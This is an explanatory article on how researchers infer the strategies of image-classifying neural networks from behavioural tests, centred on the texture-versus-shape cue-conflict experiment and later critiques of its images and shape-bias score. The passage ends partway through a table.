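# Inferring Neural Networks' Cognitive Strategies from Behavioural Tests

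## What does it mean to say that a network uses a human-like strategy?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rule that a trained network uses to tell a cat from an elephant, or can simply read it off the weights. Researchers therefore often study networks as psychologists have long studied people and animals, by presenting chosen stimuli, recording the responses and inferring the process behind them. For many leading systems they have little alternative, because the companies that built them keep the weights and training data private, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

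Such tests are meant to identify the system's strategy, meaning the information it uses and the steps by which it turns that information into a response. Strategy is distinct from accuracy, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from confusing the two.

Saying that a network performs "like a human" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the network is as accurate as a person, for example that each names 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. A stronger claim is that they also tend to get the same pictures wrong, which equal accuracy does not guarantee. The strongest is that they use the same information and follow the same steps to reach their answers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses "human-level" for equal accuracy and "human-like" for similar patterns of error, uncertainty and disagreement. It adds that a system might reach human-like judgments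 through internal representations unlike those of humans.

Accuracy is a poor guide to strategy, especially when the network and humans are both nearly perfect, as Geirhos (2020) points out for object recognition in *Beyond accuracy*. Results on individual items are more informative. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Average accuracy over all lists would have hidden this difference. A person who counts the letters one by one should find the two lists about equally hard.

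Agreement on items does not establish the strongest claim, that people and networks use the same process, although researchers often move from one to the other. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) used the same procedure to sort people and networks into strategies, based on how each learned to classify stimuli that mostly followed a rule but included some exceptions. The share of learners assigned to each strategy was markedly similar in the two groups. Without a special training order, the networks also learned the rule before the exceptions, as people did. Accuracy passed 60% after a median of 48 trials on rule stimuli and 144 on exceptions. These similarities are substantial, but a strategy label assigned this way describes a pattern of responses, and it takes a separate argument to show that the same process produced the pattern in both groups.

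### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for that argument comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels (Marr, 1982). He explained the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what a device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level describes how the device does this, through a representation (say, Arabic numerals) and a procedure that works on it (add the rightmost digits, carry when the sum exceeds 9). The implementation level describes the physical machinery, whether wires and transistors or the brain of a child doing sums on paper.

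The levels are only loosely related. Marr remarked that the child and the register may well share an algorithm although they have no physical part in common. Devices can also produce the same answers with different algorithms. One might work out 37 + 5 by carrying and another by counting up five from 37, and their totals would always match. They would differ in speed, since counting takes longer as the second number grows, and psychologists look for this kind of difference. Ku and colleagues therefore place reaction times, error patterns and similarity judgments at the algorithmic level, as evidence about representations and processes.

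Strategy belongs at this middle level. Marr's own summary uses the word at the top level, for the general logic of a computation, but work on neural networks mostly treats "strategy" and "algorithm" as near synonyms. A network's running as arithmetic on a chip is therefore no evidence against a shared strategy, just as the register can add the way the child does despite being built from transistors. Success at the same task is only weak evidence for a shared strategy. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe the risk that a model matches people at Marr's computational level, by solving the same problem, but differs from them at the algorithmic level.

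### The same strategy assumption

Observers can easily misjudge which strategy produces a behaviour. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour on its walls. This was odd, because the rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Further investigation showed that the rats were smelling the paint, not using their eyes. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared.

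Geirhos and colleagues credit the story to a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. They cite no published data, so the story should be used only as an illustration.

The maze experiment illustrates the same-strategy assumption, the unstated inference that human-like performance comes from a human-like strategy. A person would have solved the maze by looking, so one might infer that the rats did too. Geirhos and colleagues see a parallel in machine vision. People recognise objects largely by shape, and it seems natural to assume that a network which recognises the same objects does so too. As a remedy, they propose a version of Morgan's canon, the rule in animal psychology against crediting behaviour to a higher faculty when a lower one can explain it. The assumption persists. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) critiques claims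 about Centaur, a language model fitted to human responses in psychology experiments, and its central concern is the tendency to infer cognitive plausibility from behavioural performance.

### Two classifiers that always agree

A small example shows the logical gap. Suppose that a collection of photographs contains only cats and elephants. Every cat has a cat's outline and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's outline and skin. One classifier uses only the outline, and another uses only the surface texture.

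| Image | Outline classifier | Texture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cat outline, cat fur | cat | cat |
| Elephant outline, elephant skin | elephant | elephant |
| Cat outline, elephant skin | cat | elephant |
| Elephant outline, cat fur | elephant | cat |

Both classifiers score 100% on the photographs in the collection, which are all of the kinds in the first two rows. They also agree on every item, so even a perfect item-by-item match doesn't show which strategy each one uses. A million more photographs of the same two kinds would not help. The classifiers disagree only on images made with conflicting cues, and they disagree on all of those.

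The photographs also fit rules other than the outline rule and the texture rule. Two cues with two values each give four possible images, and hence 2⁴ = 16 ways of assigning the answers "cat" and "elephant" to them. The photographs fix the answer for two of the images, which leaves 2² = 4 rules. These are the outline rule, the texture rule, a rule that gives "cat" only if both cues point to a cat, and a rule that gives "cat" if either does. Philosophers call this situation underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations and is not enough to tell which is correct. Real images have many more than two cues, so even more rules fit the evidence.

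Conflict images rule out some rival explanations, but not all. They can show that a classifier uses the information in an outline, but not the steps by which it does so. One classifier might trace the whole contour while another looks only for pointed ears, and both would give the same answers in all four rows of the table. Distinguishing them would require further images, with a cat's ears on another animal's body. Shah and colleagues make the corresponding point about psychological experiments, where a model can fit the data well overall but still fail on the specific contrasts designed to distinguish between theories.

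Machine-learning practice tends to hide the problem. Developers commonly split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. The test images are new to the network, but they come from the same distribution as the training images (they are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), so any cues that occurred together in training still occur together in the test. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training data in some systematic way.

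Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to distinguish stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have solved the task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the experimenters controlled for location, which suggested that it had learned to use location. The experimenters considered shape the right answer, but nothing in the training images made location a wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the intended solution as being in the eye of the beholder.

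A drop in accuracy does not always show that a network relies on a shortcut. Networks often do badly on images that differ in any way from their training data, so if a test changes several things at once, the drop could come from reliance on a particular cue or from a general difficulty with unfamiliar images.

### Why the strategy matters in practice

A network's strategy matters beyond scientific interest because conditions change in use, and the strategy determines what the network does in conditions that nobody has tested. Geirhos and colleagues collect several cases from around 2018. Networks that seemed to classify cows well failed on cows standing on a beach, because they had used grass as a predictor of "cow". Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise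 the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. More testing on scans from the original hospitals would hardly have exposed this, but someone who knew the strategy could have predicted the failure before any patient at a new hospital was involved.

This is an argument for knowing which strategy a network uses, not necessarily for wanting that strategy to be human-like. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people do.

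### Three kinds of network

Which shortcuts a network can take depends partly on its architecture, or how its units connect. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so it had separate weights for each position in the image. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that this design would have prevented the location shortcut.

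CNNs dominated image recognition in the 2010s, and much of the evidence about strategy concerns them. Their first units respond to small neighbouring patches, and later units combine the results, so that information from distant parts of the picture comes together only through depth. On the traditional account this builds up shapes: edges form wheels and windows, and wheels and windows form a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis and challenged it with images much like the lower rows of the table above, on which CNNs mostly answered by texture and people by shape. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, long the standard training set.)

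A vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and can combine information from any of them in its first layer. It can therefore relate an animal's head to its feet early on, whereas a CNN needs many layers to do so. An architecture makes some strategies easier but doesn't guarantee that the network will use them, so whether a ViT relates the head to the feet when it recognises the animal has to be tested.

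Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from images and text together, and often answer questions about a picture in words. Like human participants, they can be given instructions, but this makes the instruction part of the experiment. Shah and colleagues warn that the performance of such general-purpose models can depend heavily on prompt wording, and changing the wording may alter the apparent strategy as well as the score.

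### Where the human benchmark came from

The idea that people categorise objects by shape owes much to a study of how children learn names. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds and adults a small U-shaped object and called it a "dax". Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the object as wooden, blue and about two inches square. The psychologists then showed participants other objects that differed from the dax in size, material or shape, and asked which was also a dax. Both children and adults tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture had changed. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias.

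The finding has generally held up, though with a good deal of variation. Samah Abdelrahim and Michael Frank pooled 71 studies in a meta-analysis, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, and found a robust overall effect. Kucker, Samuelson, Linda Smith and colleagues (2019), in their review *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, stress how much the result depends on the objects, the wording of the question and the language the child is learning.

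The same method has revealed different strategies behind similar performance. In *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) tested Gable, a Border Collie who could fetch 43 toys by name, which looks much like a child's knowledge of words. They taught him that a new object was a "dax" and covered all the objects in the same layers of cloth so that he could not identify them by scent. In ten trials out of ten he chose an object of the dax's size over a larger one, and he showed no preference for its shape. After 39 days of familiarity with the object, he tended to choose by texture instead. Gable is only one dog, but his case resembles that of the two classifiers. His fetching of familiar toys did not show which features he associated with a name, and his difference from children appeared only when he was tested with objects that varied one feature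 at a time.

The 1988 result, however, is an awkward benchmark for image recognition. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues cite it for the claim that shape is the most important cue in human object recognition, but Landau, Smith and Jones had studied how people extend a new word to a new object. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* points out that the standard task uses very simple shapes and exact matches, so a child needs to know that shape matters for names but need not analyse an object's parts and their arrangement. Kucker and colleagues add that people rely on shape more when they name a new kind of thing than when they name a familiar one, and that people recognise objects in several ways, such as identifying a dog from its silhouette or from a paw sticking out of a blanket. A fair comparison with networks therefore needs human responses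 to the same pictures of familiar objects that the networks receive.

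## How does the texture-shape cue-conflict experiment work, and what did it find?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* reports the best-known experiment in which people and networks name the same pictures of familiar objects. Geirhos and colleagues designed it to settle a disagreement from 2017 and 2018 about what CNNs learn from ImageNet, and it started a longer debate that continues. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it as still the standard test of its kind, although they dispute the reliability of its images and score.

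### Whole shapes or local patterns

In 2017, some experimental evidence supported the traditional account that a CNN assembles edges into parts and parts into whole objects. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the "dax" experiment for Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Each trial used photographs of three objects, which were a probe, an alternative with the same shape but a different colour, and an alternative with the same colour but a different shape. For example, one probe was a silver tuning fork, and its alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. They gave the probe the label of whichever alternative had more similar features in the network's last layer.

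A system with no preference would choose the shape match half the time. Inception chose it for 68% of 50 triples built from a psychology laboratory's stimuli, and for 97% of 30 triples that Ritter and colleagues collected from the web. They also trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their preference for shape varied, with no clear relation to accuracy. Ritter and colleagues warned that behavioural tests of this kind often give no insight into mechanism. In every triple the alternative to the shape match was a colour match, so the results did not show whether the network would prefer shape to texture.

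Two other studies suggested that CNNs rely on local patterns. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) altered ResNet-50, a standard CNN, so that each unit responds only to a small patch of the image. The resulting network, BagNet, scores each patch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, averages the scores over all patches and picks the category with the highest average. Averaging discards the arrangement of an object's parts, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

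A BagNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels, taken from images of 224 × 224, ranked the correct category among its five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that began the rise of CNNs in 2012. Some useful patches had little to do with the object itself. For example, the BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

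BagNets show that local information is enough to do well on ImageNet, but an ordinary CNN might still use more. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, a widely used CNN, on images that keep a photograph's local patterns but scramble their layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images very hard to recognise. It also showed little interaction between parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart. Such interactions were stronger in deeper networks, and the scrambling method doesn't work for them. The evidence for a patch-counting strategy was good for VGG-16 and weaker for the deeper networks, and Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks follow such a strategy "at least in part".

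In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and gave them to VGG-19. The network assigned a higher probability to the texture's category for 23 images and to the shape's category for 17. This is weak evidence of a preference, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time. The network favoured shape for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. For most images, its first choice matched neither cue.

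Baker and colleagues' most informative test separated global shape, the overall arrangement of an object's parts, from local shape, its short contours and small parts. They took six plain black silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise and rearranged the parts of each, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. The network still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six silhouettes, while people who saw them for one second named 23%. The researchers then kept the global shape but gave the outlines a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these silhouettes, but the network did not rank the correct label in its top five for any of the six.

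Six images is a very small sample. The network's failure on the sawtooth images is more striking because it had five guesses where people had one. The failure could still reflect a general difficulty with unfamiliar edges, although many of its wrong guesses were curly-coated dogs, as if it had treated the jagged outline as fur. Local contours are neither texture nor global shape, which complicates any test that offers only "shape" and "texture" as answers.

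### Removing one cue at a time

Geirhos and colleagues began with simpler tests. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. They added 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Manufactured objects rarely have a texture of their own, so the researchers used pictures of many examples side by side, such as rows of bottles, which means that a "bottle texture" contains many small bottle shapes.

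They turned the objects into greyscale pictures, black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges, and showed all five kinds of image to people and to four CNNs. Their accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original objects | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
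| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Textures only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The perfect scores in the first and last rows are uninformative because the researchers kept only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly. Converting the images to greyscale made almost no difference, which fits the results of Ritter and colleagues. The large gap is in the drawings of edges, where people scored 87% and ResNet-50 scored 18%, with chance at about 6%.

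This gap does not show that networks cannot use shape. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that line drawings are also unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs, which could lower the scores by itself. They therefore wanted images that look more like photographs but still separate shape from texture.

### How style transfer creates a conflict

The experiment used style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to render photographs in the style of painters such as Van Gogh. The technique takes one image for content and another for style, and uses a trained CNN to compare a third image with both.

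Each layer of a CNN applies a set of filters, and each filter responds more or less strongly at each position in the image. Let Fᵢₖ be the response of filter i at position k. An image's content is the full set of these responses in one of the higher layers. An image matches the content of a cat photograph if it produces the same responses in the same places, which preserves the layout of the cat.

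Style ignores the places. For every pair of filters i and j, the method multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

The table of these sums is the Gram matrix, and it records which filters tend to respond together. If one filter responds with strengths 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another with 3, 1 and 0, their entry is 1×3 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 3. Shuffling the three positions changes the order of the products but not their sum. The Gram matrix of a picture of elephant skin therefore captures the wrinkles but not their positions. Gatys and colleagues matched Gram matrices in several layers at once to capture patterns of different sizes.

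To make the new image, the algorithm starts from random noise and calculates a total error:

total error = α × (content error) + β × (style error)

It then changes the pixels slightly to reduce this error, and repeats this step many times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The ratio of α to β determines whether the cat or the elephant skin dominates. Gatys and colleagues acknowledged that content and style can't be completely separated, and that usually no image matches both perfectly.

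The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues generated 1,280 of them, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a cat with cat fur, and so did not conflict. This left 1,200 images.

### Putting the same question to people and networks

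Ten people classified the cue-conflict images. In each 2.2-second trial, a fixation square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200, then a mask of visual noise for another 200. A grid of 16 icons, one for each category, then appeared for the remaining 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicked on one.

The brief exposure and the mask come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). These CNNs pass information only from input to output, whereas the brain also has many feedback connections. The mask reduces the influence of feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the human results reflect what people see at a glance.

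The instructions favoured neither cue. The experimenters told participants to click on the object they saw and to guess if unsure, and said there was no right or wrong answer. Participants received feedback in a practice session, but only on ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture agree.

The networks' outputs are 1,000 narrow ImageNet labels such as "tabby cat", which had to be matched to the experiment's 16 broader categories, such as "cat". Geirhos and colleagues did this with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. According to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), only 227 of the 1,000 labels belong to any of the 16 categories. The original procedure from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* added up the probabilities of all labels in a category and chose the category with the highest sum. The 2021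 paper averaged the probabilities instead.

Whether the probabilities are summed or averaged can change the answer, since ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog and few kinds of elephant. For example, a network might spread a probability of 0.30 evenly over 100 breeds of dog and give 0.10 to each of two kinds of elephant. "Dog" then scores higher if the probabilities are summed (0.30 against 0.20), but "elephant" scores higher if they are averaged (0.10 against 0.003).

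### Calculating the shape bias

Each response to a cue-conflict image can match the shape category, the texture category or neither. If nₛ is the number of shape matches and nₜ the number of texture matches, then:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

An invented network that gives 240 shape answers and 560 texture answers to the 1,200 images has a shape bias of 240/800, or 30%. The formula excludes the other 400 answers, which match neither shape nor texture (perhaps "clock" for a cat with elephant skin). A second invented network with 30 shape answers, 70 texture answers and 1,100 of neither kind also has a shape bias of 30%, although it rarely recognises either the shape or the texture.

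In practice, many responses are omitted. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reported that a ResNet-50 they had trained on ImageNet matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. About 40% of its responses matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues also noted that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

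### What people and networks answered

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. All four networks scored below 50%, which means they favoured texture: AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Three other CNNs, one very deep, one very wide and one very compact, also preferred texture. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, did too, so the preference was not specific to ImageNet. All these networks date from the 2010s, and later architectures and training methods have produced quite different scores.

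This result does not contradict that of Ritter and colleagues, because a network can prefer shape to colour and also prefer texture to shape. The tasks differed too. Ritter and colleagues compared new objects by their similarity, while the cue-conflict experiment had networks classify images into familiar categories.

Geirhos and colleagues ran controls to test how much the human result depended on the instructions. They told a second group of ten people to ignore texture and answer by shape, and the results barely changed. They told a third group to ignore shape and answer by texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias. The human preference for shape therefore did not come only from how people interpreted a vague instruction. Since the third group had difficulty answering by texture, people may also have answered by shape partly because they found the textures hard to identify.

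In another control, Geirhos and colleagues made the conflict images by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs, much as Baker and colleagues had done. People again answered mostly by shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than they had with style-transfer images, which fits the nearly even split that Baker and colleagues had found for VGG-19. Geirhos and colleagues considered the silhouette images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly. Even so, the size of a network's texture preference evidently depends on how experimenters make the conflict images.

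### Training on repainted photographs

The experiment so far could not show whether CNNs prefer texture because of their architecture or because of their training data. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur could now have the brushwork of any painter, so texture no longer helped to predict the label, while the outline mostly survived. They used a different, faster style-transfer method than for the test images, so that the result would not depend on a single technique.

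They then trained ResNet-50 on this collection, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. This is the study's clearest causal result. The architecture stayed the same, so convolution does not make the texture preference unavoidable.

To check that the repainting had removed the useful local patterns, the researchers also trained BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet. The top-5 accuracies, in percent, were these:

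| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

ResNet-50 reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs after training on the repainted images, but only 16.4% on repainted images after training on photographs. The BagNets' accuracy fell much more than ResNet-50's when they had to learn from repainted images. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a clear sign that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to integrate information over long distances. However, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches still reached 48.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, where random guessing would give 0.5%. Small patches must therefore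 still contain useful information after repainting, probably in the form of short contours. A network that relies partly on local shape could have a shape bias of 81%, so this score does not show that ResNet-50 had learned to use global shape as people do.

The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, although it did worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues credited this robustness to its shape-based representation, but their own results give reason to doubt that explanation. On a standard set of 15 corruptions, training on Stylized-ImageNet alone gave about the same average error as ordinary training (77.3 against 76.7), while training on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet reduced it to 69.3. Mummadi, Subramaniam and Hutmacher (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, later found no clear correlation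 between shape bias and robustness. They attributed the improvement to the variety of styles in training and regarded the shape bias as a by-product.

### From different answers to different strategies

In the abstract, Geirhos and colleagues write that their results reveal "fundamentally different classification strategies" in people and CNNs. In the discussion, they conclude more cautiously that the strategies might be very different. They considered this difference a problem for using CNNs as models of human vision, since similar accuracy on ordinary photographs had hidden it.

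When style transfer combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, people nearly always name the shape, while these networks name the texture more often. The two groups must therefore use the information in such images differently, which refutes the claim that the networks and people had the same strategy throughout.

To conclude that the networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture, one must also assume that the cue which wins a conflict is the one they mainly rely on when the cues agree. This assumption fails for a simple classifier that adds up its evidence, giving texture a weight of 0.55 and shape a weight of 0.45. If both cues are equally clear, texture wins every conflict and the shape bias is 0%, yet shape contributes 45% of the evidence on every ordinary photograph.

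The responses also don't reveal the steps that produced them. A network that answers "elephant" to a cat with elephant skin could be averaging evidence from many independent patches, as a BagNet does, or it could be representing the cat's outline but giving it little weight.

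## Does the cue-conflict score measure a preference for texture?

ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% looks like a preference for texture, and many researchers have also taken it to describe how the network recognises ordinary photographs. Critics dispute both readings, arguing that the images favour texture, that the formula hides important differences between networks, and that tests with conflicting cues can't show what a network depends on when the cues agree.

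### Contours and colours in the textures

The experiment assumes that style transfer takes only the texture from one picture and only the shape from the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of contour. In one of their examples, a boat is painted with a "chair" texture, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to fragments of chairs rather than to a surface pattern.

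Geirhos and colleagues allowed for this by defining texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes. By that definition, repeated fragments of chairs are a texture, so we can't tell from a "texture" answer whether a network uses surfaces or the contours of small parts.

Kim and colleagues checked how well style transfer separates shape from texture. They measured how accurately a range of CNNs and ViTs recognised each category in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. If style transfer preserved whole shapes, categories easy to recognise as silhouettes should also be easy to recognise by shape in the conflict images. Instead, shape recognition in the conflict images mainly tracked performance on the edge drawings, which Kim and colleagues treat as a measure of local shape. Texture recognition also correlated with the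 shape measures, although it should have been unrelated to them.

People find many of the images hard too. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of conflict images, and they correctly named 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. In the original study, other participants recognised 90% of the texture pictures shown alone. The procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the suspicion that people answered by shape partly because they could not identify the textures.

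### Texture in the background

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so elephant-skin texture covers both the cat and the empty space around it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in a CNN, because a CNN gathers local evidence from every part of the image.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested this by fading the background of the original images to white in six levels, from full texture to none. They also replaced naming with a comparison closer to the "dax" task. Each trial had an anchor image, a shape match with a different texture, and a texture match with a different shape. They compared the images' features in the network's second-to-last layer and counted a shape choice if the anchor was more similar to the shape match than to the texture match. Every trial counts as either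 a shape or a texture choice, so the score omits no responses.

With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials. All the networks chose shape more often as the background faded. On a white background, ResNet-50 had a slight shape bias, and the ViTs chose shape in 70–80% of trials. Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they repeated the test with the original naming procedure, so the change did not depend on the new task.

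These results show that the background greatly increases the measured preference for texture, but they are weaker evidence that the networks prefer shape. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong shape bias. One reason might be that the anchor and its shape match always came from the same source photograph, so their outlines were identical and overlapped exactly. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more than half the time. But the outlines were still identical, and matching two copies of one cat's outline is easier than recognising that two different cats have the same kind of shape.

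When they used new shapes and textures instead, the shape bias was lower overall, although trained networks chose shape more often than untrained ones.

### Icons that show outlines

In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons, which Burgert and colleagues describe as silhouettes. An unsure participant might have matched an outline in the picture to the outline of an icon. The control in which Geirhos and colleagues told people to answer by texture does not rule this out, because those participants also chose from icons.

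Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, listed alphabetically, with an extra button for "not clear". But they did not show people the conflict images, so we can't learn from their study how much the icons mattered. The icons could only have affected the human score, because the networks never saw them.

### What the score hides

The shape bias is a ratio, so networks that differ greatly in how well they recognise the cues can get the same score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* proposes correcting the score for accuracy.

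This matters when researchers use the score to track progress, because the shape bias can rise as a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, which damages their internal representations. Their accuracy on ImageNet fell, but their shape bias on the conflict images rose. On separate tests of shape and texture, the networks became worse at recognising both.

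Ignoring the ImageNet labels outside the experiment's 16 categories can also change an answer. Suppose a network scores "rabbit" highest and "cat" second. If "rabbit" is not among the permitted categories, the experiment records "cat", and the network gets credit for recognising a cat even though it scored "rabbit" higher.

Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, restricting the labels raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. The shape bias of individual networks changed much less than these averages suggest. For ResNet-50, it was about 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set. Restricting the labels therefore makes networks look much better at recognising the images, but it does not explain why ResNet-50 favours texture.

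### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

A more basic problem is that, even with better images and a better formula, a conflict test measures only preference, meaning which cue wins when the two disagree. Burgert and colleagues wanted to know about reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when one cue is missing. Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well a network recognises a category from one cue, regardless of how it uses the other.

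| Quantity | What the network receives | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two cues that point to different categories | Which category it names |
| Reliance | An ordinary image with one cue removed or weakened | How much its accuracy falls |
| Sensitivity | One cue by itself | How well it recognises the category |

The simple classifier from the previous section, which gives texture a weight of 0.55 and shape a weight of 0.45, also shows how preference and reliance can differ. If it names a category only when the evidence for that category reaches a threshold of 0.3, it still chooses the texture category in every conflict.

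If the texture is removed from an ordinary cat image, "cat" still gets 0.45, which is above the threshold, so the answer is correct. If the shape is removed instead, "cat" gets 0.55 and the answer is again correct. The classifier always prefers texture but doesn't rely on either cue, because each can replace the other.

If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier still prefers texture, but it now relies on texture completely and fails whenever texture is missing. Its answers to the conflict images are unchanged, so the conflict test can't distinguish the two versions.

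A test of reliance can also miss cues that the classifier uses. With the lower threshold, removing shape or texture alone has no effect, so a researcher might conclude that the classifier uses neither. The researcher would have to remove both to find that it needs at least one.

### What happens when one cue is weakened

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance with 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. To weaken shape, they cut each image into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid, with patches about 75 pixels wide, mainly disturbs the overall arrangement, which they call global shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape, such as the contours of a head or a wheel.

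They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but tends to preserve strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

They checked these transformations with four measurements. Two tracked texture, using the variation within small windows and the amount of fine detail. The other two tracked shape by comparing the edges and brightness gradients of the altered image with those of the original. In the averages below, 1 means no loss.

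| Transformation | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
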